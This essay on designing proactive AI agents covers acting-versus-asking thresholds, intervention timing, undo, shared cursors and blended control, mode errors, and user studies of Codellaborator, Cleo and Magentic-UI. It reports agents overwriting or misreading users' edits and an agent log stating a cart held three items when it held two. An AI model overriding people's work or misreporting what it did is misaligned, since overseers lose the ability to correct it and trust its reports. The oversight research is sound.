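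Asking is a safe alternative only if the user considers the question. Suppose the accountant notices 40% of wrong changes in the sheet, and approves three in ten unwanted proposals without reading them or checking them later. Asking about an unwanted change is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × (−2), or −0.11. The agent should now do nothing when p is below 0.72 (up from 0.33), ask when p is between 0.72 and 0.82, and act when p is above 0.82 (down from 0.89). The threshold for acting falls only because asking has become less useful. When the user is inattentive, the best choice is often to leave the row alone until she gets to it.

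### Triggers and timing

An agent also needs to choose when to offer help. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely it estimated the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

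More recent systems respond to what the user does. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built Codellaborator, a programming assistant that ran on GPT-4 and could send messages or edit code unasked. Six events could trigger it:

- the user did nothing for 30 seconds
- the user finished a block of code
- the user ran the program
- the user pasted in several lines
- the user wrote a comment
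- the user kept some code selected for 15 seconds

In a laboratory study with 18 computer science students, these events produced 398 interventions. Participants used 53% and ignored or didn't notice 35%. The other 12% were disruptions, in which participants stopped to deal with the intervention, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it.

Participants engaged with 73% of the interventions triggered by large pasted changes, the highest rate of any trigger, followed by 69% for comments and 67% for running the program. Finishing a block of code triggered the agent most often, 107 times, but participants ignored about half of those interventions. Many acknowledged the finished block and asked whether the user needed anything else.

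Pauses were a poor signal for when the agent should act. Pu and colleagues had treated inactivity as a sign that the user had attention to spare or was stuck, but participants said they were usually thinking. They preferred to try solving the problem first and then ask for help themselves. Comments and selections were also ambiguous, even though participants engaged often with the agent when it responded to comments. One participant wrote comments as notes to self, and others selected code just to keep their eyes on it.

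Yet participants in Luo and colleagues' puzzle experiment liked an agent that acted when they paused. The difference is probably that they had set the idle time themselves, and so had decided in advance what a pause would mean. On average, the AI stepped in after about 7 seconds of inactivity, while people with a help button waited about 5 seconds before pressing it. Several participants said the timed help arrived when they were stuck.

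The preference is fairly weak. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at an average of 5.0 out of 7, against 4.1 for those with the button, but with 22 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). It became significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the type of help could have affected both. Preferences also seem to depend on how a person works. In a third group, which had no AI, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would want help on demand, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error said they would want it after failed attempts.

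It may be better for an agent to offer help when the user finishes a step than when the user pauses. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to a commercial code editor and followed 15 professional developers through five days of their normal work. Developers opened 52% of the offers to review code they had just committed (saved to the project's history as a completed set of changes) and 46% of the offers that followed an unclear request to the AI. When the assistant suggested another idea just after they had rejected an AI edit, they opened only 31% of the offers and actively dismissed 62%, and one developer compared these offers to advertising.

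Someone who has just committed code is probably ready to evaluate it, as one participant said, so this may also be a good time to catch the agent's errors, though the study did not test that. For the accountant, the nearest equivalent is finishing all of one supplier's invoices. The agent could then show her all its changes to that supplier's rows together, while she still remembers the orders.

Some notices can't wait for a convenient moment, though. If the payment for row 31 leaves in ten minutes and she is halfway through another supplier, waiting for her to finish costs £630. The agent should interrupt when an error will soon become permanent, and hold other notices until the next break in her work. A failed check, such as a total that no longer balances, justifies an earlier interruption when a payment depends on it.

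Language models may not be good at deciding when to speak. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), a benchmark for agents in group chats, found that models had difficulty choosing the moment and tended to speak too early. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), a separate controller chose the moments better and faster than language models did, and the suggestions also improved. The models in that comparison included ones with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, so a frontier model might do better. A separate controller still has the advantage that a designer can inspect its threshold and raise it when the user's attention falls.

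Using a language model to grade the agent's initiative is risky too. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports that model judges were fairly tolerant of agents that misjudged how far to intervene, but a single such mistake sharply reduced human participants' trust. A developer who relied on those judges could release an agent that people find presumptuous. The loss of trust may have some benefit for oversight, since a user who trusts the agent less will probably check more of its work.

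### Speed, disruption and understanding

Pu and colleagues also compared three versions of their assistant, and each student completed a small Python project with each version. The first version responded only to requests. The second took initiative but gave no sign of where it was working. The third took initiative in the same way but also showed the agent's own cursor and status in the editor, and let people attach conversations to particular lines of code.

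| | Requests only | Initiative, no visible presence | Initiative with visible presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Felt disruption (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

Participants felt more efficient with the versions that took initiative, and they spent less time reading each response. But they did not finish the projects significantly faster. Projects took about 17 minutes on average across all versions. Pu and colleagues suggest that people may have read faster because the help arrived when they needed it. Many of the unprompted messages could also have contained little, or people could have read them less carefully.

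Initiative clearly increased disruption. The agent's visible presence seemed to reduce it, but the difference between the two versions that took initiative was not statistically significant. Awareness differed significantly only between the version that waited for requests and the one that took initiative invisibly.

The stage of the work mattered too. Debugging accounted for 26% of the interactions but only 7% of the disruptions. A person whose program has just failed usually wants help. Pu and colleagues stress that writing new code accounted for more disruptions than any other stage, with 18, or about a third, but it also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so it was not unusually disruptive. Most of the other disruptions came while people were planning, reading or tidying their code, which together made up only about 30% of interactions.

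The evidence on control and understanding comes mainly from interviews. Six participants worried about relying too much on the agent and losing control, and one described "fighting against the AI" over how to build the program. Several said they understood the code less well. Another said the generated code looked very convincing, which made it tempting to accept it and move on. Half of the participants came to rely on the agent to write code and became reviewers. One participant who felt the agent was taking over went back to giving it one instruction at a time, and found this way of working easier to follow and check. Yet the questionnaire showed no significant difference in how much control people felt they had, and four participants said they could still steer the work.

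The study did not measure how many of the agent's errors participants missed. Participants had automated tests for each project, and their programs passed all the tests in 50 of the 54 attempts. The finished programs therefore mostly worked, but the tests may have caught errors that participants would have missed.

The measures can reward poor oversight, because a participant who accepts a wrong edit counts as successfully engaged, while one who notices the error and reverses the edit may be counted as disrupted. A developer who tuned an agent to increase engagement and reduce disruptions could end up with one whose errors people accept more readily.

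Speed is similarly hard to interpret in the field study by Kuo and colleagues. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. But the unprompted suggestions were more often patches that developers could apply directly, and the timings excluded rejected suggestions. Only 27% of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable. If developers accepted suggestions quickly while doubting their reliability, they may have saved some of that time by skipping checks. The researchers did not collect the code, to protect the developers' privacy, so they could not measure whether it got better or worse.

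This gap is common in the field. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 systems in which a person and a program analyse data together. Sixteen were meant to be faster than a person working alone. Ten were meant to be more accurate than the AI alone, which usually means that a person is supposed to correct the AI's mistakes. Interviews with users were the most common form of evaluation, and only eight of the 36 papers compared the shared system with a person or an AI working alone. The other 28 could show that people liked a system, or that its algorithm worked, without showing that people corrected the AI's mistakes.

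People can have trouble judging an AI as they work, even when it makes no mistakes. In the puzzle experiment, eight of the 44 people with AI help doubted its usefulness, and some called its moves random or pointless, although the solver always took the shortest route to the solution. People who can't recognise good moves without an explanation may also fail to recognise bad ones.

### Drafts, undo and actions that cannot be reversed

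The designer of an invoice agent is therefore unlikely to find a trustworthy value for n in the existing research. Until somebody measures it, the safest approach is to limit the harm from a missed error. A draft has no outside effect until a person commits it, and undo restores the earlier state. Both help even if the user is not very attentive.

The confidence an agent needs before acting depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose the accountant notices 40% of wrong changes. If a missed error is worth −2, the agent should act when its confidence is above 0.89, as before. If she can easily repair the error whenever she finds it, making it worth only −0.2, the threshold falls to 0.76. If the error sends a large sum to the wrong account and is worth −20, the threshold rises to 0.98, a level of confidence that few agents could justify about a particular invoice.

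Kaur and colleagues make a related point using a model from research on initiative at work. Tightly prescribed duties are at the centre, where departing from the rules threatens safety or coordination. In the surrounding zone, employees may use their own judgement, and initiative is useful because people can still correct missteps. Beyond that zone, even well-meant initiative becomes overreach. Paying a supplier belongs in the centre, filling in a missing invoice number belongs in the middle zone, and sending an unrequested email accusing the supplier of a billing error is probably overreach.

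Mistakes in code are usually easier to catch and correct than mistakes in payments or messages. A developer can work on a separate copy, compare versions, run tests, and ask a colleague to review the changes before customers receive them. If a fault still gets through, the developer can often restore the previous version. A payment can't be tested in the same way, because a bank will transfer money that nobody owes. Getting it back depends on the supplier or the bank. A message is even harder to take back, since a correction doesn't make the recipient forget a confidential price or an accusation.

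These differences depend on what the action does, so the type of file is only a rough guide. An agent that writes a program to delete customer records or publish a password has only produced a draft, but running the program can do permanent damage immediately. A changed spreadsheet cell is easy to reverse unless banking software reads it and pays automatically. The designer therefore has to trace all the effects of each action, including those in other systems.

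LookOut is a good model for drafting. It filled in the appointment, let the user correct the details, and added it to the calendar only if the user saved it. An agent that commits its draft after thirty seconds without an objection loses most of this protection, because the user may be looking at another window. Agents should make payments and send messages only after the user approves them.

A draft protects against an error only if the user has some chance of noticing the error before she approves the draft. If the accountant approves forty prepared payments with one click on Friday, the draft for row 31 gives her little more protection than an immediate payment would. The agent would protect her better by leaving the original £4,180 in place, proposing £4,810 beside it, and preparing no payment for that row until she had chosen between them.

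Undoing an agent's mistake is difficult in a shared document because the ordinary undo command reverses the latest changes first. If the agent made a mistake in row 31 and the accountant has typed for an hour since, she would have to undo her own work to reach it. The agent's changes therefore need a separate history, so that she can reverse one without touching the rest. Even a separate history becomes less useful as other work builds on the error. By Friday she may have copied the total into a cash forecast and sent it to her manager, and restoring the cell will not correct the forecast or what her manager received.

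Some products can also delay an irreversible action to give the user time to cancel it. A ten-second delay before an email goes out helps a person who notices a slip while clicking "send", but it does little for a user who didn't know the agent was writing an email. The delay should be based on how long users take to find the agent's errors. If the accountant usually finds them when she finishes a supplier's invoices, the agent should hold that supplier's payments at least until then.

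## Sharing a cursor and a document without losing track of who is acting

A separate history of the agent's changes helps the accountant only if the software correctly records which ones the agent made. That gets difficult when both are working in the same place. Suppose she types £4,180 back into row 31 while the agent is still going through the column. The agent might treat her figure as a correction, a new typing error, or something it wrote itself. If the figure then changes again, she might think she mistyped it.

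How easily people can tell who is acting depends largely on how the user and the AI agent share the pointer. The user may point only to show the agent what she means, the agent may take over her pointer, the agent may have its own pointer, or the software may blend both inputs into one movement.

| Arrangement | What the user can see | How she can stop the agent | What she may misattribute |
|---|---|---|---|
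| Her pointer only tells the AI what she means | Her own pointer and the AI's response | She doesn't ask, or she discards the response | Her own meaning: she may think the AI understood "this" as she did |
| The agent takes over her pointer | One pointer, moving without her | A key that works without the pointer | A click that lands where the other party had moved the pointer |
| The agent has its own pointer | Two pointers, if both are in view | A stop control, while she keeps her own pointer | Changes out of view, and anything the two still share, such as an account |
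| Both inputs blend into one movement | One pointer that may follow neither input | A separate stop control, or pushing against the agent | The movement itself, which she may believe is all hers |

### One pointer or two

In May 2026 Google DeepMind showed experimental demos of a pointer connected to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *From Prompt to Pointer Engineering*, the software captures what is around the pointer, so a user can say "Fix this" or "Move that here" without explaining what "this" is. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Interactive AI Magic Pointer Demos* gives the example of a user who hovers over a table of statistics and asks for a pie chart.

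The user starts everything here, so there is little doubt about who is acting, but the AI may misunderstand what she is pointing at. If the accountant points at row 31 and says "fix this", she might mean the amount, the whole row, or the disagreement with the order. PC Gamer's *'What if behind the pointer, there was an AI model'* quotes DeepMind's pitch: "Current models require precise instructions, but our AI-enabled pointer removes that burden." That burden has some value for oversight, because someone who has to type "change the invoice amount to match the order" may realise halfway through that she doesn't want that. The AI could restore some of this protection by outlining on screen what it took "this" to mean and stating the change before making it.

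When an agent takes over the user's pointer, the two are using traded control, in which person and machine take turns and only one is in control at a time. The agent is easy to follow because only one thing on the screen is moving, and it is clear who did what as long as both keep track of whose turn it is. But suppose the agent has moved the pointer onto "Approve payment", and an accountant clicks, thinking it is still over row 12. The payment goes out, the bank records a click from her computer, and she doesn't know that she approved anything. She also can't rely on an on-screen stop button, because the agent is moving the pointer she would need to press it.

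OpenAI avoided this problem by giving Codex its own cursor. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, tells users that they can stop a task or take over the computer at any time, and that they should cancel if Codex starts working in the wrong window. The advice is sensible, but a user busy in another application may not see which window Codex is in. OpenAI also recommends staying present when Codex handles payments or account settings, which gives up much of the benefit of working in parallel.

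Even with separate pointers, a user and an agent may still share a browser, an account and a clipboard. Users who want to keep browsing while Codex works in their browser should ask it to use a different one. OpenAI warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account, so a bank's records could show the accountant's name on payments that Codex submitted. Codex can also interact with the clipboard in the application it operates. If the accountant uses the same clipboard, she could paste a figure she never copied.

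Changes that Codex makes through desktop applications may also be missing from its review pane until somebody saves the file and the project tracks it. An open spreadsheet could therefore contain changes that she wouldn't see in the pane. If the bank allows it, giving the agent its own login would correct the bank's records, but the spreadsheet would still need its own record of who changed what.

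### Blending two inputs into one movement

In shared control, person and machine act on the same thing at the same moment, and the system combines their inputs. The method comes largely from robotics, where people steer robot arms from a distance. Steering this way is slow and clumsy, so the robot predicts what the person is reaching for and helps. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, proposed a common description of such systems as blends of the user's input and the robot's prediction. An earlier abstract, *Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), gives the rule, which in the terms used here is

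movement = (1 − a) × user + a × agent

where a is the agent's share of control, between 0 and 1. At 0 the user moves the pointer alone, and at 1 the agent does. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that a should depend on how good the prediction is, so it may change from one moment to the next.

Suppose the accountant pushes the pointer 10 units to the right, which is (10, 0), while the agent pushes it 10 units up, which is (0, 10). If a = 0.6, the pointer moves

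0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 10) = (4, 6)

It goes up and to the right, in a direction that neither of them chose. She knows that she pushed right and sees the pointer drift upwards, but she can't work out what the agent intended, because she doesn't know a. Several combinations produce exactly the same movement:

| Agent's share (a) | Agent's input | Resulting movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−2, 12) | (4, 6) |
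| 0.6 | (0, 10) | (4, 6) |
| 0.8 | (2.5, 7.5) | (4, 6) |
| 1.0 | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |

The agent may have a modest share of control and be pulling hard away from her direction, or it may have full control and be heading roughly the same way she is. In the bottom row her push has no effect, and she would have had even less reason to suspect this if the agent had also been aiming to the right.

Stopping a blended movement is also awkward. If she lets go of the mouse, the agent's share still moves the pointer by (0, 6). To hold the pointer still, she has to push against the agent with a / (1 − a) times its force. At a = 0.6, that means pushing 15 units down. At 0.9 she would have to push nine times as hard as the agent, and at 1 no push would be enough. A blended system therefore needs a separate stop control, or a rule that sets a to 0 as soon as the user pushes the other way.

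*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes an experiment in which eight students moved their own arms to steer a two-armed robot called HERB and grasp the farther of two objects. In a timid mode, the robot's share of control grew with its confidence but never became full control. In an aggressive mode, the robot took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers told the robot the correct object in half of the trials. In the others, it kept predicting the nearer object until the student's movements clearly pointed to the farther one.

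Trials took 28 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. The timid mode was faster when the robot was wrong, and the aggressive mode was faster when the robot was right and the task was hard. Dragan and colleagues estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. People could easily notice when the arm moved towards the wrong object, but the estimate doesn't include the effects of mistakes that nobody notices.

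Some students followed the robot's motion in aggressive mode without realising they were not in control, and thought it matched their own movements very well. This did no harm because the robot was doing what they wanted, but people who think they are doing all the steering have no reason to watch for the robot's mistakes.

Blending can also make it harder for the robot to predict what the user wants. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that when a robot pulls strongly towards the wrong goal, the user's resistance distorts the movements the robot is supposed to learn from. Users can try to make their intentions clearer by exaggerating their movements, with mixed success. After four people practised this with HERB, a score for how well the robot predicted their goal rose from 0.19 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. For four others, who steered a simulated robot with human proportions, the score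 rose from 0.21 to 0.42.

Blending helps most when the user's own signal is poor. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study in which four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down, controlled a cursor through a cap that recorded their brains' electrical activity. A camera-based AI inferred what they were aiming for and helped them move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. In a second task, they moved four blocks with a robotic arm. Everyone was significantly faster with the AI. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with its help and could not complete the task without it.

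*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that the AI raised the rate of reaching cursor targets 2.1-fold for the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant. It makes sense that people with the least precise control would gain the most, though one person's result is not a general estimate. The tasks suited blending because the possible goals were few and visible, and participants could see straight away if the cursor went to the wrong one.

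The accountant can already move a mouse precisely, so blending helps her much less. It also doesn't work for most of her decisions, which have no sensible midpoint. If the software applied the rule to row 31 with a = 0.6, it would blend her £4,180 with the agent's £4,810 and enter £4,558, which appears on no document. An office agent could reasonably use blending to help someone click a small button, but not to decide what a cell should contain.

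### Feeling in control

A person can also lose control without feeling that anything has changed. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) tested how help with pointing affects the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They measured it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were, so shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of agency.

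In one experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer to whichever of two targets they chose, while software pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. Hitting the target caused a beep after a short delay, and participants estimated its length. They did this 36 times at each of four levels of assistance.

| Assistance | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
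| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

Coyle and colleagues found that the sense of agency was about the same with mild help as with none, dropped between mild and medium help, and then did not change significantly. They had expected it to fall gradually as the help increased. They suggest there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help people without making them feel less responsible for the result. The evidence for a tipping point is moderate. The drop from mild to medium help was clearly significant (p < .01), but the overall difference between the four levels of help was borderline (p = 0.05), and the experiment tested only one kind of assistance.

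These results also show why the feeling is a poor measure of control. At the medium level, the software helped only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high level, the pointer went quickly to a target once the person had left the starting area, even if they stopped moving. They had lost much of their actual control, but the measure did not register it. The students who unknowingly followed HERB are a more direct example. People can also feel less control than they have. The accountant may feel that she hardly did anything when she approves a payment the agent has prepared, although her click decides whether the money leaves.

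Coyle and colleagues deliberately made it very unlikely that the computer would misread where a person was heading. They left open how people's sense of agency responds when a system gets their intentions wrong, which matters more for oversight. Bergström and colleagues (2022) later cautioned that it is unclear whether objective measures like this one and people's own ratings concern control in the same sense. A better test of whether the accountant can control the agent would be to have the agent do something wrong and see whether she can stop it.

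### Mistakes about who is in control

Someone who types a password with caps lock on presses keys that would be right if caps lock were off. The chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as doing what would be appropriate if a device were in one configuration, or mode, when it is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993) examined the problem in a report for NASA, which includes a chapter called "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", on how pilots work with cockpit automation.

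When a person shares a task with an agent, the most important mode is who is in control. The accountant makes a mode error when she presses the mouse button without knowing that the agent has the pointer. A wrong belief can also lead her to do nothing. If the agent's pointer is resting on row 31, she may assume the agent is dealing with the mismatch, when in fact it has stopped and is waiting for her.

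*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what it will do next. It also reports that mode-related problems were present in four then-recent accidents involving highly automated airliners. The accountant could have any of these difficulties. She might think the agent is only suggesting changes when it is making them. She might know that it is making changes, but not that it will treat her correction as another typing error. Or she might expect it to stay paused, not realizing that it will resume because she has stopped typing.

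Keeping track of who is acting is probably harder when the agent can start by itself, because it can change mode while the user is looking at something else. If it starts only on request, it changes mode when she asks it to, so she has at least one reliable cue.

A mode error occurs only when a person has lost track of the mode and the machine responds differently to the same input in different modes. Designers can therefore reduce these errors by making the mode obvious or by making it matter less.

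In *Terminal Is All You Need*, De Masi (2026) argues that coding agents work well in a terminal, where people type commands and read the results as text, partly because it is always clear whose turn it is. The user has the initiative by default, and the agent returns it when it finishes. De Masi recommends that agents in graphical programs follow explicit rules about when to pause for approval, show the steps they plan to take, and let the user redirect them easily. The argument draws mainly on software development, and De Masi proposes an experiment to test it but does not report one.

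Strict turns also keep the agent from taking much initiative, because it always has to wait. A designer could instead divide the sheet by supplier. The agent could work on any supplier whose rows the accountant doesn't have open, but would have to stay out of the others until she moves on.

The agent's pointer and status, like those in Codellaborator, should show where the agent is and whether it is working, waiting or stopped. If the pointer is in row 31 and the accountant's screen shows only rows 1 to 20, she can't see it, so she also needs a marker at the edge of her window.

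Each changed cell should show who changed it, when, and what it contained before. If the accountant corrects one digit in the agent's figure, or approves forty changes at once, the history should still show that the figure came from the agent. Otherwise a colleague who looks at the sheet next month will think the accountant worked it out.

**The user's input should always take precedence.** Before writing to a cell, the agent should check whether the user has changed it since the agent last read it. If she has, the agent should leave it alone or ask. This rule would have kept her £4,180 in row 31. The agent has to keep following the rule after the conflict, since changing the figure back two hours later would only delay the problem. The rule can't prevent the user's own mistakes, but the agent can point those out in a comment without overwriting anything.

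The user needs to be able to stop the agent immediately. If the agent changes a spreadsheet cell every two seconds and the user takes six seconds to find the stop button, the agent makes three more changes after she has decided to stop it. A single key would be faster. The agent should also report which actions it completed and which it abandoned, because a half-finished transfer between two sheets may be worse than a finished one.

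### Two agents in Figma

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent without most of these protections, saw what went wrong, and then built another. Both agents worked in Figma, a program where several people can edit the same design at once. The first took spoken instructions and carried them out in visible steps, while a small character floating over the canvas showed where it was working. Ten professional designers each used this agent to make a section of a web page and then a whole page.

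Seeing the steps helped the designers follow the work. All ten could anticipate what the agent would do next. Five noticed that it had misunderstood the task before it finished, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. One designer preferred watching the steps to reading the agent's explanations: "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." This is encouraging for oversight, though nobody counted the misunderstandings that designers missed.

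Once they could see the work, most designers also wanted to join in. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas as a whole without recording who had made them, so it sometimes reverted the designer's edits or misread them. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent was working and kept their ideas for the interview afterwards. Six of the ten said they were already reluctant to interrupt agents because of experiences with other products. The study's most important finding for oversight may be that poor attribution discouraged people from correcting the agent.

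The second agent, Cleo, tracked the user's actions separately from its own. One module analysed what the user had changed while the agent was idle. Another distinguished the user's actions from the agent's during each step and summarised them separately. A third updated the agent's plan only when the user's actions conflicted with it or suggested a new direction. Cleo gave priority to the user's edits. Users could also stop it at any time with a button, or call it by name to give new instructions, which it took into account at its next step.

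Son and colleagues then ran a two-day study in which ten designers used Cleo for two tasks on the first day and discussed recordings of their work in interviews on the second. They analysed 214 turns, each running from a user's request until the agent finished or the user stopped it. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a designer could do several things in one turn.

| What the designer did while Cleo worked | Share of turns |
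|---|---|
| Left Cleo to work and did something else | 70.1% |
| Watched without intervening | 68.7% |
| Worked on the design alongside Cleo or reused its unfinished work | 31.8% |
| Gave further instructions or a new task | 28.5% |
| Stopped Cleo | 8.9% |

Designers often switched from one to another within a turn. But in 67 of the 214 turns (31.3%), they left Cleo to work unwatched the whole time. Every intervention followed a period of watching, so in those 67 turns no one was in a position to correct a mistake before Cleo had finished.

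Watching did not always lead to a correction either. Designers who didn't yet know what Cleo could do tended to watch to the end, even when they saw a reason to step in, to find out how well it would do. Four of the ten sometimes let a problem go because they had their own work and correcting Cleo seemed burdensome. Seven stopped Cleo when a correction felt like too much trouble. The 8.9% therefore doesn't measure how often Cleo made mistakes or how often designers caught them.

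An edit can be ambiguous even when the agent knows who made it. When the accountant changes £4,810 back to £4,180, she could mean that this delivery was short, that this supplier often ships short, or that the agent should never change amounts. Son and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat fine adjustments as corrections to apply from then on, and treat a user copying its unfinished work as a sign that it deserves more autonomy. The second idea seems risky for oversight, because the accountant may copy the agent's total into her cash forecast without checking it. A safer agent would apply her correction only to the row she edited and ask before applying it elsewhere.

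Another of their suggestions carries less risk. They found that designers who looked at the area where Cleo was working and moved their pointer towards it usually intervened within seconds, so they propose that the agent pause at that point. An unnecessary pause would waste a few seconds, while a useful one would let the user correct a mistake before the agent built on it. They haven't tested this yet.

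Designers using Cleo often worked alongside it, which people who used the first agent had learned to avoid. But the two studies had different participants and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the change came from separating the user's actions from the agent's. Son and colleagues also did not measure how often Cleo misread an edit, or how many of its errors designers caught. A professional can see many errors in a page layout, but the wrong amount in row 31 looks normal.

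Cleo also started a turn only when the designer asked, so the designer knew that it was about to act and roughly what it would work on. The accountant had no such warning when her agent reached row 31, and people may watch an agent less when they don't know it has started.

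## Showing the agent's work and asking for approval

A user who doesn't know the agent has started can still catch its mistakes if it asks for her approval before doing anything serious or leaves a record for her to check. Many agents do both. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is a useful example because it combines most of these controls and researchers have watched people try to find its errors.

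*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lead program, the orchestrator, divides a task among specialised agents. One operates a web browser, another writes and runs code, and another handles files. The orchestrator can also give a step to the user.

### The controls in Magentic-UI

**Editing the plan.** When the user enters a task, the orchestrator asks about anything unclear and then shows a plan as a short list of plain sentences. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for a new plan or accept it, and nothing runs until the user accepts. An accountant's plan might include the step "Correct invoice amounts that contain typing errors". If she changed it to "List invoice amounts that differ from the order", the agent would leave row 31 alone. Misunderstandings are easy to fix at this stage because the agent hasn't yet done any work based on them. But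 the user has to foresee the problem, and the accountant might not, because correcting typing errors sounds harmless.

**Taking over the browser.** While the agent works, the user sees a live view of its browser beside a running description of its actions. She can pause it at any time, and if she starts using the browser herself, the agent gives up control immediately. The agent's browser is separate from hers, so the two don't share logins. People who tried the system took over when it was slow or made mistakes. They also wanted to go back to an earlier step, change it and rerun the task from there. The agent sometimes failed to follow their changes to the plan.

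Developers decide when the agent must ask for approval by labeling each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always brings up an approval prompt, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy something, so a second language model decides whether that particular click needs the user's approval. In the accountant's case, the agent would probably change a cell without asking and first prompt her before making a payment.

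Each completed step collapses to a heading, which the user can open to see the action trace, a record of the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots. At the end, the user gets an answer and can ask the agent questions about it.

To estimate how much this involvement helps, Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with another language model playing the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, when the agent hadn't produced one. The simulated user helped only when the system called on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would notice an error that the agent hadn't pointed out.

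### What people miss in an action trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary Magentic-UI display. These appear to be the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues report as their user study, so the two papers provide one body of evidence here.

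| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The errors were small. In the pizza task, one participant had added two side dishes. The log listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was visible on the page. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated one.

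Some wrong results weren't oversight failures, because the person noticed the problem but either couldn't correct it or chose not to. Three people noticed the estimated ticket price but still didn't get the right answer. One person noticed an error in the recipe list but thought the result was good enough.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A text summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, most of whom had also taken part in the first study, then judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with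 different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took about two minutes longer per task with the specification than with the other displays.

For the final study, the researchers built a display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

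| | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results typically vary. When participants found an error, they were on average 41 seconds faster with the new display, and the standard deviation of their times was about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives 0.66, and a small correction for the number of observations brings it to 0.65. The minus sign means participants took less time with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium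 one and 0.8 a large one.

The new display had a medium effect on how quickly people found errors, hardly any effect on accuracy, and a large effect on people's confidence in wrong answers they had accepted. All three estimates are imprecise. The interval for speed includes zero, so the display may not have helped people find errors faster, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

The gain in accuracy is even less useful for oversight than 0.18 suggests. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, 24 of them about wrong answers. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of those 24 errors with both the ordinary display and the new one. Correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 only because participants rejected two fewer correct answers with the new display.

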